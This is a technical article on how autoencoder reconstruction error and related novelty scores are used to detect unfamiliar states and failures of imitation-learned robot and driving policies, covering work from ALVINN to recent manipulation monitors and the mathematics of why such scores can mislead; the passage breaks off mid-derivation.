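# Random network distillation and reconstruction error as novelty scores for imitation-learned robot policies

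## Learned robot policies and unfamiliar states

Random network distillation (RND) and reconstruction error both measure how little an input resembles a neural network's training data. Roboticists use them to monitor robots that learned a task by copying human demonstrations. Such a robot can fail without warning in situations the demonstrations did not cover, and each method produces a novelty score that should rise in those situations. Reconstruction error is the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. RND uses the error of a network trained to match a second network with fixed random weights. Neither method needs examples of failure, and both need little enough computation to run while the robot moves. Published tests on robots range from visual navigation in 2017 to the vision-language-action models of 2026, large networks that turn camera images and a written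 instruction into movements.

### Imitation learning and how errors build up

In imitation learning a person performs a task a few dozen times or more, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats the recording as an ordinary prediction problem. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write its goal as

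$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t, a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The network $\hat\pi$ that comes out is the policy. It maps what the robot observes to a probability distribution over actions, and the robot executes a sample from it. The recording can be short. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, taught a pair of inexpensive arms to slot a battery into a remote control from 50 demonstrations, and the arms succeeded in 96% of trials.

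Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. A robot running a learned policy violates this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes how errors accumulate as a result. A slightly wrong action puts the robot in a slightly wrong state, though the error in the state can be much larger than the error in the action. The policy must then compute its next action from that state. Noise in the machinery adds to the deviation. After enough steps, the robot reaches a state that no demonstration contains, where training has not constrained what the policy will do.

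In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, one gripper lifts a Velcro cable tie and the other grabs it in mid-air to thread it through a loop. An error of a few millimeters in the first grasp grows to more than ten by the insertion. The robot lifted the tie in 92% of trials and finished the task in 20%. Zhao and colleagues attributed much of the failure to poor visibility, because the black tie barely showed up against the dark background in the camera images.

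*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a policy can do as its errors accumulate, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a form of the bound in which a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, independent errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes per attempt, while the bound allows 10.

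The worst case is harsher for continuous actions, such as a robot's joint angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) built a family of control problems on which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from demonstrations grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though disturbances in these systems die out by themselves. In their simulation of one such system, a controller that did nothing eventually beat every learned policy. They designed these problems to be hard, and they also prove that plain behavior cloning works when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which fifty tidy demonstrations of one task may not do.

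Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the classic remedy, DAgger. It runs the learned policy, collects the expert's correct action for each state the policy reaches, adds these to the training data and trains again. The new data covers states the robot actually reaches, but an expert must label them on request, which Zhao and colleagues call time-consuming and unnatural for someone who steers a robot remotely.

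### Diffusion, flow matching, action chunks and embeddings

Most of the policies that later monitors are applied to are generative, meaning they produce an action by transforming random noise. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought one such method, diffusion, from image generation to robot control. A *diffusion policy* starts with an array of Gaussian noise in the shape of an action sequence. Given the current observation, a network estimates the noise in the array, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. These steps repeat until a clean action sequence remains. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same observation can lead to different actions. This helps when some demonstrators pushed a block from the left and others from the right, because an average of the two pushes would be useless.

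*Flow matching* achieves the same result through a smoother process. *Where Should Action Generation Begin?* (2026) describes how the network learns a velocity field, and the software draws a noise sample and moves it along that field until it becomes an action. *π0* (2024), a vision-language-action model, generates its movements this way.

Both kinds of policy usually return an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before computing a new one. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking raised the success rate on 90 simulated manipulation tasks from 68.9% for single-step policies to 89.2%. Zhao and colleagues saw average success rise from 1% with single steps to 44% with chunks of 100 steps.

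The two groups disagree about why chunking helps. Zhao and colleagues credit the smaller number of decisions, which leaves fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested a policy that makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On the same 90 tasks, it did even better than chunking, at 94.0%. They attribute this to the earlier observation having had less time to drift from the demonstrations. Chunking slows the drift but does not end it. On a harder simulated task, hanging a tool on a frame, their chunked policy still failed about a quarter of the time.

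An *encoder* first turns the camera images into a vector, which the policy's software joins with the robot's joint readings to form the *observation embedding*. In Chi and colleagues' design, the encoder trains together with the rest of the policy and runs once per chunk, and the camera images affect the actions only through it. If the encoder discards the color of the tablecloth, the color cannot affect the movement. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore look for anomalies in the embedding rather than in the raw images, where many differences don't affect what the robot does.

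### Why monitors learn from successes

Failures are hard to collect, which makes it difficult to build an alarm by training a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Römer and colleagues point out that provoking failures endangers the robot and whatever is near it. Failures are also too varied to list. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) watched a single policy try to place a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early in some attempts and late in others. Sometimes it came down tilted, in several different ways, and sometimes the robot never picked it up. A classifier trained on the slips might well miss the tilts. Xu and colleagues cite one project that had its robot reset the scene by itself to gather failures, and it needed about 2,000 trajectories.

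Successes come almost free. Demonstrations are successes by selection, and a policy that mostly works supplies more of them in its *rollouts*, complete attempts at the task from start to finish. Römer and colleagues made do with 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Data of this kind, successful demonstrations or rollouts, is the *nominal data*. A novelty score is a function $s$ that someone fits to nominal data alone so that it takes low values there and, with luck, higher values elsewhere. Its input $x_t$ at time $t$ may be an image, an observation embedding or an embedding together with an action chunk. The decision rule is then

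$$\text{raise an alarm at time } t \text{ if } s(x_t) > \eta_t$$

where the threshold $\eta_t$ comes from the scores of a *calibration set* of successful rollouts, commonly by a statistical procedure called conformal prediction. One alarm at any moment flags the whole rollout as a predicted failure.

### Rare, under-trained or about to fail

The rule is based on Xu and colleagues' explicit assumption that failures must lie outside the training data, since that data consists of successes. But a high score could mean that the input is rare in the nominal data, that the policy lacks the data it would need to act well on this input, or that the robot is about to fail.

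A green towel is an unusual input for a robot that learned to fold towels from 200 demonstrations, all with white towels. Whether the policy lacks data for it depends on whether the color changes the embedding in a way that changes the actions. If the robot folds the green towel anyway, this is *benign novelty*, and an alarm would interrupt it needlessly. The outcome has to be tested, since it can't be predicted by intuition. Xu and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with a robot that cleans up spills. It had trained with white and gray towels, and with a green one it sometimes succeeded but typically failed.

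A crumpled towel is the easy case for a monitor because it is unfamiliar and the robot will probably fail. Few or no demonstrations start that way, and the data lack the motions needed to smooth the towel out. When Xu and colleagues gave a folding robot a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, the robot usually failed.

Suppose a white towel, laid flat as in the demonstrations, slips from the gripper halfway through the fold. Until then, the observations are familiar and the policy has plenty of data, so novelty scores should stay low. Afterwards the gripper is empty at a point where it holds cloth in the demonstrations, and the score may jump. Xu and colleagues saw such jumps at the moment the square left the gripper. An alarm at that point is useful, but the failure has already begun. Some failures never look strange. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*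 (2026) gives the example of a policy that confidently puts an object down in the wrong place. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, treat such cases as a separate category and use a vision-language model to monitor whether the task is progressing.

How rare a state is in the demonstrations does not determine whether the policy needs more data there. Suppose only two demonstrations began with the towel turned by 45 degrees, but many began at 40 and 50. A start at 45 degrees is rare, yet the policy can interpolate from the nearby angles. The policy may still need more data for a view that appears in every demonstration if the right action depends on a small detail, such as which corner lies on top.

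More data reduces *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task or the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators folded the left side first and half the right, a well-trained policy will split its actions between the two sides however many demonstrations it gets, so its actions will have a large but harmless spread. The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is a *deep ensemble*, which measures the disagreement among several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. Training and running several networks multiplies the computation required, which is much of the appeal of a single score that takes little compute.

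*EqC* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning after deployment, argues that a monitor should be judged only on task failure, because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes and often fail in familiar ones through slips or accumulated control error. That is the right standard for deciding when a person should take over, but success and failure can be hard to tell apart. Xu and colleagues noticed that their robots' successes in unfamiliar conditions were often slow and jerky, and suggested that some of them should perhaps be labeled failures.

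### Measuring a failure alarm

Researchers test an alarm on rollouts whose outcome they know. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the alarm flags, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts that it leaves alone. *Balanced accuracy* is their mean:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR})$$

If 20 of 100 rollouts fail, and the alarm flags 15 of the failures and 24 of the 80 successes, the true positive rate is 15/20 = 0.75. The alarm does not flag the other 56 successes, so the true negative rate is 56/80 = 0.70. The balanced accuracy is 0.725.

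Ordinary accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, would be 71/100 = 0.71 here, lower than the 0.80 for an alarm that never sounds. Balanced accuracy gives 0.5, the same as a coin toss, to an alarm that never sounds and to one that always does. But it doesn't show that 24 of the 39 alarms in the example are false, which an operator would care about. Xu and colleagues also report a *weighted accuracy*, which multiplies the true positive rate by the share of rollouts that succeeded and the true negative rate by the share that failed, then adds the results. The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger weight, the reverse of ordinary accuracy. In the example, weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.74.

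None of these measures accounts for when the alarm sounds. Römer and colleagues measure this with *detection time*, the time of the first alarm divided by the maximum length of a rollout, averaged over the failures that the alarm correctly flags. A low detection time doesn't show that an alarm is good, because an alarm that sounds at the first step of every rollout has a perfect one. They therefore propose *timestep-wise accuracy*, which is balanced accuracy with each correctly flagged failure counted as one minus its detection time. If the alarms for the 15 flagged failures in the example sound, on average, 40% of the way through the maximum rollout length, each failure counts 0.6 on average, the true positive rate falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the timestep-wise accuracy is 0.575. An alarm that flags every rollout at the first step scores 0.5, as does one that waits until the last step and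 then classifies every rollout correctly.

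## Reconstruction error and the first robots that used it

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that copies its input through a narrow middle. Its first half, the *encoder* $f$, turns an input $x$ into a much shorter vector $z = f(x)$, the *bottleneck*. Its second half, the *decoder* $g$, has only $z$ to work from and produces the copy $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Training adjusts both halves to minimize the average squared difference between inputs and copies over the $N$ examples of nominal data:

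$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - g(f(x_i)) \rVert^2$$

After training, the novelty score of a new input $x$ is the same squared difference, $s(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$. For images, researchers usually divide it by the number of pixels to get the mean squared error.

The bottleneck is too small to hold an arbitrary input, so the network can only reach a low error by exploiting regularities in the nominal data. For example, if images have two pixels and the two are equal in every training image, one number is enough to copy each image. The encoder takes the average, and the decoder writes it twice. The image (3, 3) comes back unchanged and scores 0, while (3, 1) comes back as (2, 2) and scores 1 + 1 = 2. But (300, 300) also scores 0 because its pixels are equal, even if no training pixel exceeded 5. Reconstruction error can therefore be low for inputs that are far from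 the training data.

### ALVINN, a driving network that copied its own input

Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, applied the idea to ALVINN, a small network that steered the Navlab, a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. ALVINN was an early example of behavior cloning. A person drove for about three minutes, over a quarter to half a mile of road, while a camera took several hundred 30-by-32-pixel images. The network learned to produce the person's steering direction from each image.

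Pomerleau added a second set of outputs to the network, one per pixel, and trained it to reproduce its input image while it learned to steer. Both tasks used the same few hidden units. He reasoned that, with so little capacity, these units would mainly encode features common in the training images, such as the position and direction of the road's edges. They could not accurately encode a road with a different number of lanes, so the reconstruction would be wrong, and the steering probably would be too because it depended on the same units.

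His score was a correlation instead of a squared difference. For an image $I$ and its reconstruction $R$ he computed

$$\rho(I, R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

where the bars denote averages over pixels and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The reconstruction error was $1 - \rho$. Correlation ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which Pomerleau wanted because these can vary even when the road is familiar.

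Pomerleau then tested a network trained for one-lane roads on a quarter-mile drive that began on a single-lane path and, after a fork, ended on a two-lane street. At each point he measured the steering error, the difference between the curvature the network chose and the curvature a person steered. Across the drive, the steering error and the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92. This was one short drive with one large change, and any two quantities that jump at the fork and stay high on the wider street will correlate strongly. Still, Pomerleau compared his score with how badly the network steered, while several later papers only checked whether a score could tell a new kind of scene from an old one.

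Pomerleau used the score to set the vehicle's speed, so that it drove faster when the reconstruction was good and slower when it was poor. When a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sudden rise in the error confirmed that the vehicle had reached it. He also ran several networks side by side, each trained on one type of road, and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. With this arrangement the Navlab drove itself on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. A high error for all the networks indicated that none of them suited the road.

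Pomerleau worried that reconstruction forces the hidden units to encode everything in the image, including details irrelevant to steering, though he had seen no harm from this in his tests. He suggested giving the autoencoder its own hidden units if this became a problem, but he did not know whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering mistakes. Some later designs shared hidden units between reconstruction and control, and others separated them.

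Pomerleau's discussion also cites Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers, who had modeled the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, as an autoencoder. In 1995 Gluck and Myers joined Nathalie Japkowicz in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, which used an autoencoder as the classifier. They trained it only on positive examples of a concept and rejected any new example that it reconstructed badly. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it needed few or no negative examples. Robot monitors use the same one-class method, with successful behavior as the positive class.

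### Richter and Roy's fallback for unfamiliar places

A robot that drives fast through an unknown building has to decide how to take corners it cannot see around. *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (Richter, 2017) describes how most planners plan a short way ahead, move, and plan again. They allow only motions through parts of the map that the robot has already observed, which is safe but slow. Richter's doctoral work at MIT replaced this restriction with a learned estimate of the probability that a candidate motion will end in a collision, including motions that go beyond what the robot can see.

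Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used a deep network to estimate the probability of a collision from raw camera images. Images help because they show what a place looks like well beyond the distance at which a robot can measure its geometry accurately. The planner can then weigh speed toward the goal against the risk of a crash. The network predicted collisions and left the choice of motion to the planner, so it did not imitate a person's driving. But it shared the weakness of a cloned policy, because it returned a probability for any image, including images from places unlike its training data.

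The usual remedy would have been to estimate uncertainty from the spread of predictions, either across an ensemble of networks or across several runs of one network with random parts switched off (dropout). Richter and Roy doubted that such methods could efficiently give accurate estimates on inputs very different from the training data. Networks trained on the same hallway may agree about a scene that was not in their training data.

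They therefore trained an autoencoder on the training images and used its mean squared error to decide whether to trust the collision network. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, describe how they set the threshold $\eta$. They collected the reconstruction errors of all the training images and took the 99th percentile, so an image counted as novel if its error exceeded that of 99% of the training images. The robot's estimate for an image $x$ and a candidate motion $a$ then amounted to

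$$p(\text{collision} \mid x, a) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{net}}(x, a) & \text{if } s(x) \le \eta \\ p_{\text{prior}}(m, a) & \text{if } s(x) > \eta \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the map built so far. The prior encodes the conventional safety constraint, so in a novel place the robot goes back to driving cautiously.

This threshold is set so that about one training image in a hundred lies above it. An occasional false alarm only makes a car with a fallback drive cautiously for a moment. A robot arm halfway through a grasp rarely has such a harmless fallback, and in mobile manipulation a high reconstruction error has instead been used to call a person.

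The fallback also lets the robot gather its own training data. In a new kind of place, the autoencoder's error is high, so the robot drives slowly while its camera records images. Richter's labeling technique is self-supervised, meaning that the labels come from the robot's own data instead of human annotators. Training on the new images makes the place familiar, and the robot can then drive faster there. Richter points out that such a system could start with no training at all. Every place would be novel at first, so the robot would drive as cautiously as a conventional planner until it had learned enough to do better.

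They tested the system on a model race car in hallways. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than the safe baseline. In novel environments, it reverted to the prior behavior. An earlier collision predictor in Richter's thesis, which did not work from raw images, had reached up to twice the speed of conventional planners.

The speed gain comes from the collision network. The autoencoder makes it acceptable to switch that network on, but this depends on how reliably it detects where the network is wrong, which the speed gain does not measure. Hallways are also an easy setting, because images from one type of building look much alike. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy noted that their environment was highly structured and that pixel-by-pixel error would not work for more varied training images, such as those of real roads.

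### A variational autoencoder inside a steering network

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, moved to real roads and, like Pomerleau, put steering and reconstruction in one network. Theirs was a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), in which a probability distribution replaces the fixed bottleneck vector. For each of its $k$ bottleneck numbers, called latent variables, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The software draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, with $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder builds the copy from the draw. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a weighted penalty

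$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distributions are from standard normal ones. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Without the penalty, training could shrink each $\sigma_j$ toward zero, and the network would become an ordinary autoencoder. The reconstruction error can again be the novelty score. Because each draw gives a slightly different copy, a VAE also supplies a spread for every pixel.

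Amini and colleagues recorded about four hours of driving around Boston with a camera on a Toyota Prius, and used three hours for training and one for testing. Each image had 66 × 200 pixels in three colors, or 39,600 numbers, and the bottleneck had 25 latent variables. They chose 25 after also trying 15, 50, 100 and 400. They trained one of the variables to match the curvature of the path that the human driver took, so the bottleneck contained the steering command. The other 24 had no labels. When the researchers varied these one at a time and decoded the result, some controlled lane markings, surrounding vehicles or the weather in the image.

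The added reconstruction task made steering slightly less accurate, so Pomerleau's worry about irrelevant features was reasonable. On held-out data, the steering loss was about 14% higher than that of a plain steering network of nearly the same design, and the researchers reported a mean error of 1.4 degrees of steering-wheel angle.

Their novelty score divides each pixel's error by how much the copies vary at that pixel:

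$$D(x) = \left\langle \frac{\left| x^{(p)} - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\hat{x}^{(p)}\right] \right|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\hat{x}^{(p)}\right]}} \right\rangle_p$$

Here $x^{(p)}$ is the value of pixel $p$, the mean and variance come from 20 random draws of the latent variables, and the angle brackets average over the pixels. An error of 0.2 at a pixel contributes 2 if the reconstructions typically vary by 0.1 there, and 10 if they vary by 0.02. So an error counts for more where the network normally reproduces the image consistently.

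The threshold was the 95th percentile of $D$ over the training images, all taken by day. The score flagged 97% of frames taken at night and every frame from a recurring camera fault that made the white balance wrong. Both conditions change nearly every pixel, so they are easy to detect. A night frame also counted as a correct detection whether or not the network would have steered wrongly in it.

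Amini and colleagues found that mean uncertainty, measured by the spread alone, was about 18 times higher for the test images with the worst steering predictions than for those with the best. Most of the bad cases showed the car at a steep angle to the road, a view that was rare in the training data. Uncertainty also rose in sharp turns. The researchers attributed this partly to the scarcity of sharp turns in the data and partly to the short stretch of road visible in a bend, which more training data would not change.

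Because $D$ divides by the spread, errors count for less where the copies varied most, which was around neighboring vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road. Amini and colleagues attributed this variation to the bottleneck having no room for less meaningful details like these. Discounting errors may be right for the snow, but it's harder to defend for a car in the next lane.

They also used the latent variables to find rare examples in the training data. By dropping images from the most crowded regions of the latent space, they trained on half the data in each pass and reached their lowest loss in roughly half the iterations.

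### Scoring what the steering network attends to

Valerie Chen, Man-Ki Yoon and Zhong Shao at Yale went back to a separate autoencoder but trained it on *saliency maps*, which show the pixels that contributed most to the steering network's output, instead of raw images. An autoencoder trained on raw images must reproduce clouds and shop signs, which vary widely on real roads but should not affect steering. Chen and colleagues computed the maps by passing each image through the trained steering network and applying VisualBackProp, a method that combines the network's activations from its deep layers back to its early ones and is fast enough for real-time use.

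To check that the maps depend on the task, they trained one steering network on the correct angles and another on random ones. The first network's map highlighted areas such as the edge of the road, but the second's did not, since it had nothing meaningful to learn.

They also replaced mean squared error with the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For a patch $x$ of the input and the matching patch $y$ of the copy,

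$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{2\mu_x \mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}$$

The first fraction compares the mean brightness $\mu$ of the two patches, and the second compares their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ with their variances $\sigma^2$. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominators away from zero. The score is 1 for a perfect copy and about 0 for an unrelated patch. If the two patches have the same contrast, the second fraction reduces to Pomerleau's correlation, apart from the constant. The first fraction penalizes differences in brightness.

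Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference between mean squared error and SSIM by altering one photograph in two ways. Adding random noise gave a mean squared error of 91.7 and increasing the brightness gave 90.6, so the two versions scored almost the same. SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy version and 0.98 for the brighter one. Chen and colleagues considered this the right order because convolutional networks tend to tolerate brightness changes better than noise.

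Their main experiment used a public collection of more than 45,000 road images from Mountain View, California, released by the online school Udacity, and images from a model car on an indoor track. The autoencoder was tiny, with three hidden layers of 64, 16 and 64 units for maps of 9,600 pixels. They trained it on saliency maps of the road images and tested it on 500 held-out road images and 500 track images. The average SSIM between the maps and their reconstructions was about 0.7 for the road images and close to zero for the track images, and the method classified all the track images as novel. The older method, which used squared error on raw images, produced blurry copies of both kinds and separated them poorly. Squared error on saliency maps separated them better than the older method did, but not as well as SSIM on saliency maps.

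Noise was harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues added it to the road images, the saliency maps still showed some lane markings, and the scores of clean and noisy images were closer together than those of road and track images. SSIM still separated clean from noisy images, but squared error did not. These scores measure whether an image resembles the training set, and the team said explicitly that they did not try to determine whether the steering prediction was correct.

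Their next paper took up that question. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, dropped reconstruction and trained a second network to predict the steering network's mistakes. Its inputs are the saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last layers. Its output estimates

$$n(x) = | y - p(x) |$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted steering angle and $y$ the correct one. An image is novel if the estimate exceeds the 99th percentile of its values on the training data, the cutoff that Richter and Roy had used.

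This detector needs examples of large errors, and Chen and colleagues got them in two ways. They trained both networks in parallel, so the detector could learn from mistakes that the steering network stops making on its training images once it is fully trained. They also attacked the steering network with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that most increases the steering error. In one example, a change of $\epsilon = 0.001$, invisible to the eye, moved the predicted angle from 0 to 26 degrees. The detector was worse at separating attacked images from clean ones when the researchers left out the saliency map, the attacks or the parallel training.

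They compared it with plain autoencoders and VAEs, with and without saliency maps, on three collections: the Udacity images, road images released by Comma.ai, and images of their own track. Each method trained on one collection and had to flag images from another. In most cases, a method flagged either all of the new images or none. The plain autoencoder trained on Udacity roads flagged none of the track images. These images were new to it, but the track looked so simple that they had a lower reconstruction error than the training images.

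The gap widened on altered images. Autoencoders on raw images could not tell attacked images from clean ones, and using saliency maps helped but left a large overlap. The task-aware score rose with the size of the attack, but this test was only partly independent because the detector had trained on attacks of the same type. Brightness was a fairer test. As the researchers brightened the images, the steering error increased and the task-aware score rose with it, while the autoencoders' reconstruction losses did not reflect the change. A year earlier, the same group had described SSIM's low sensitivity to brightness as an advantage. The steering errors suggest that a convolutional network's tolerance for brightness has limits.

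The drawback of this approach is that it cannot learn from nominal data alone. It needs a correct answer for every training image and an easy way to cause failures. For a steering network, recorded driving provides the answers and small pixel changes cause the failures.

### Choosing a detector for a walking robot

In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020), Lorenz Wellhausen, René Ranftl and Marco Hutter compared reconstruction error with competing methods on the same data. They wanted a legged robot to judge which outdoor ground it can walk on. A classifier trained on safe and unsafe terrain does well in familiar surroundings but tends to be overconfident elsewhere. They instead trained anomaly detectors, using ground the robot had crossed as the nominal data. The detectors took different combinations of color images, depth images and surface normals, which give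 the direction that each bit of ground faces.

One of the detectors was an autoencoder, scored by its reconstruction error. Another was Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a network $\phi$ to map all nominal inputs close to a fixed point $c$ and uses the squared distance $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$ as the score. The network doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so it can ignore detail.

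They also tested a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network $h$ that transforms the nominal data into a standard normal distribution $p_Z$. Because the transformation is invertible, the probability density of any input has an exact formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(h(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second term corrects for how much $h$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. The novelty score is $-\log p(x)$, which is high where nominal data are sparse. A flow has no bottleneck and can reproduce every input exactly, so its reconstruction error would be zero everywhere and useless as a score.

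Wellhausen and colleagues measured each detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike balanced accuracy, it does not depend on a threshold. The best detector was a normalizing flow applied to the output of a feature extractor, a network that condenses the image into a vector. With color, depth and surface normals as input, its AUROC exceeded 0.95, and it also performed well on data from different environmental conditions.

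The best method in this comparison did not reconstruct anything or work on raw pixels, and a comparison of whole systems cannot fully separate those two advantages. The result applies to terrain, where the question is whether a patch of ground resembles ground the robot has crossed. A walkable surface that the robot has never tried also looks anomalous, which is another form of benign novelty.

Learned navigation still uses detectors of this general kind. *InFeR* (2025) detects failures of imitation-learned visual navigation and learns from successful data only. Its paper cites both Richter and Roy's paper and the terrain comparison.

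## What reconstruction error measures

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) sets out the usual argument for using reconstruction error as a novelty score. The argument is that a network that compresses nominal data through a bottleneck and still reconstructs them well must have learned their structure, such as which features occur together. It will do badly at reconstructing an input that lacks this structure, so a large error marks a novel input. Engineers still build monitors on this argument, such as the one in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), which reconstructs short windows of time-series data on the premise that the error rises in anomalous states.

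An alarm also depends on the reverse, that a small error means a familiar input. But Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) point out in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that training lowers the error on nominal data and does nothing to keep it high elsewhere.

### The linear case

The simplest autoencoder has no nonlinear units. It multiplies the input by one matrix to get the bottleneck vector, or *code*, and multiplies the code by another matrix to get the copy. If the data have mean zero and training reaches the optimum, this network is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Let the columns of $V$ be the first $d$ of these directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. The copy is then $VV^\top x$, and the novelty score

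$$s(x) = \lVert x - VV^\top x \rVert^2$$

is the squared distance from $x$ to the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that those directions span.

Suppose the nominal data are zero-mean Gaussian with two independent coordinates, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. A linear autoencoder with one hidden unit keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$, so its reconstruction error is $s(x) = x_2^2$. The point (100, 0) scores 0 although it lies 100 standard deviations from the mean, while (0, 0.3) scores 0.09 and lies only 3 standard deviations away. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the nominal errors would be about 0.066, so the detector would flag (0, 0.3) but not (100, 0).

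The network has learned which line the data lie near, but not which part of the line they occupy. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that this happens with any number of dimensions. Any point on the flat surface can be written as $a = Vc$. Its copy is $VV^\top Vc$, which equals $Vc = a$ because $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, so the error is exactly zero. A point on the surface can therefore be arbitrarily far from every training example and still have zero error.

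The code contains the missing information. In the example the code is $x_1$, so a density estimate fitted to the codes would flag (100, 0), but it would miss (0, 0.3), whose code of 0 is average. Adding the two squared deviations, each divided by its variance, gives $x_1^2/1 + x_2^2/0.01$, which is 10,000 for (100, 0) and 9 for (0, 0.3). A Gaussian density would put them in the same order. Bouman and Heskes mention an earlier method by Denouden and colleagues that adds a similar distance, computed on the codes, to the reconstruction loss. They also warn that distances and densities among the codes do not always work in practice.

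### What a denoising autoencoder measures

A *denoising autoencoder* receives a noisy version of each training example and has to return the clean one. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the best possible network of this kind computes. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the data have density $p$, then for small $\sigma$ the optimal reconstruction $r(x)$ satisfies

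$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2 \, \nabla \log p(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p(x)$ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A noisy point probably came from the side where the data are denser, so the best guess at its clean version lies a little way uphill. The reconstruction error is then

$$s(x) = \lVert r(x) - x \rVert^2 \approx \sigma^4 \, \lVert \nabla \log p(x) \rVert^2$$

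which depends on how steep the log density is at $x$ and not on how low it is.

For a single Gaussian, this improves on the linear case. In the example above, the gradient is $(-x_1, -x_2/0.01)$, so (100, 0) correctly scores higher than (0, 0.3), at $10{,}000\,\sigma^4$ against $900\,\sigma^4$. But deviations along directions in which the data barely vary still count for too much. The point (5, 0) is five standard deviations out and scores only $25\,\sigma^4$, far below (0, 0.3), which is three standard deviations out.

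With two clusters the score fails in a different way. Let the nominal data be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centered at −3 and +3. The gradient of the log density works out to

$$\frac{d}{dx} \log p(x) = -x + 3\tanh(3x)$$

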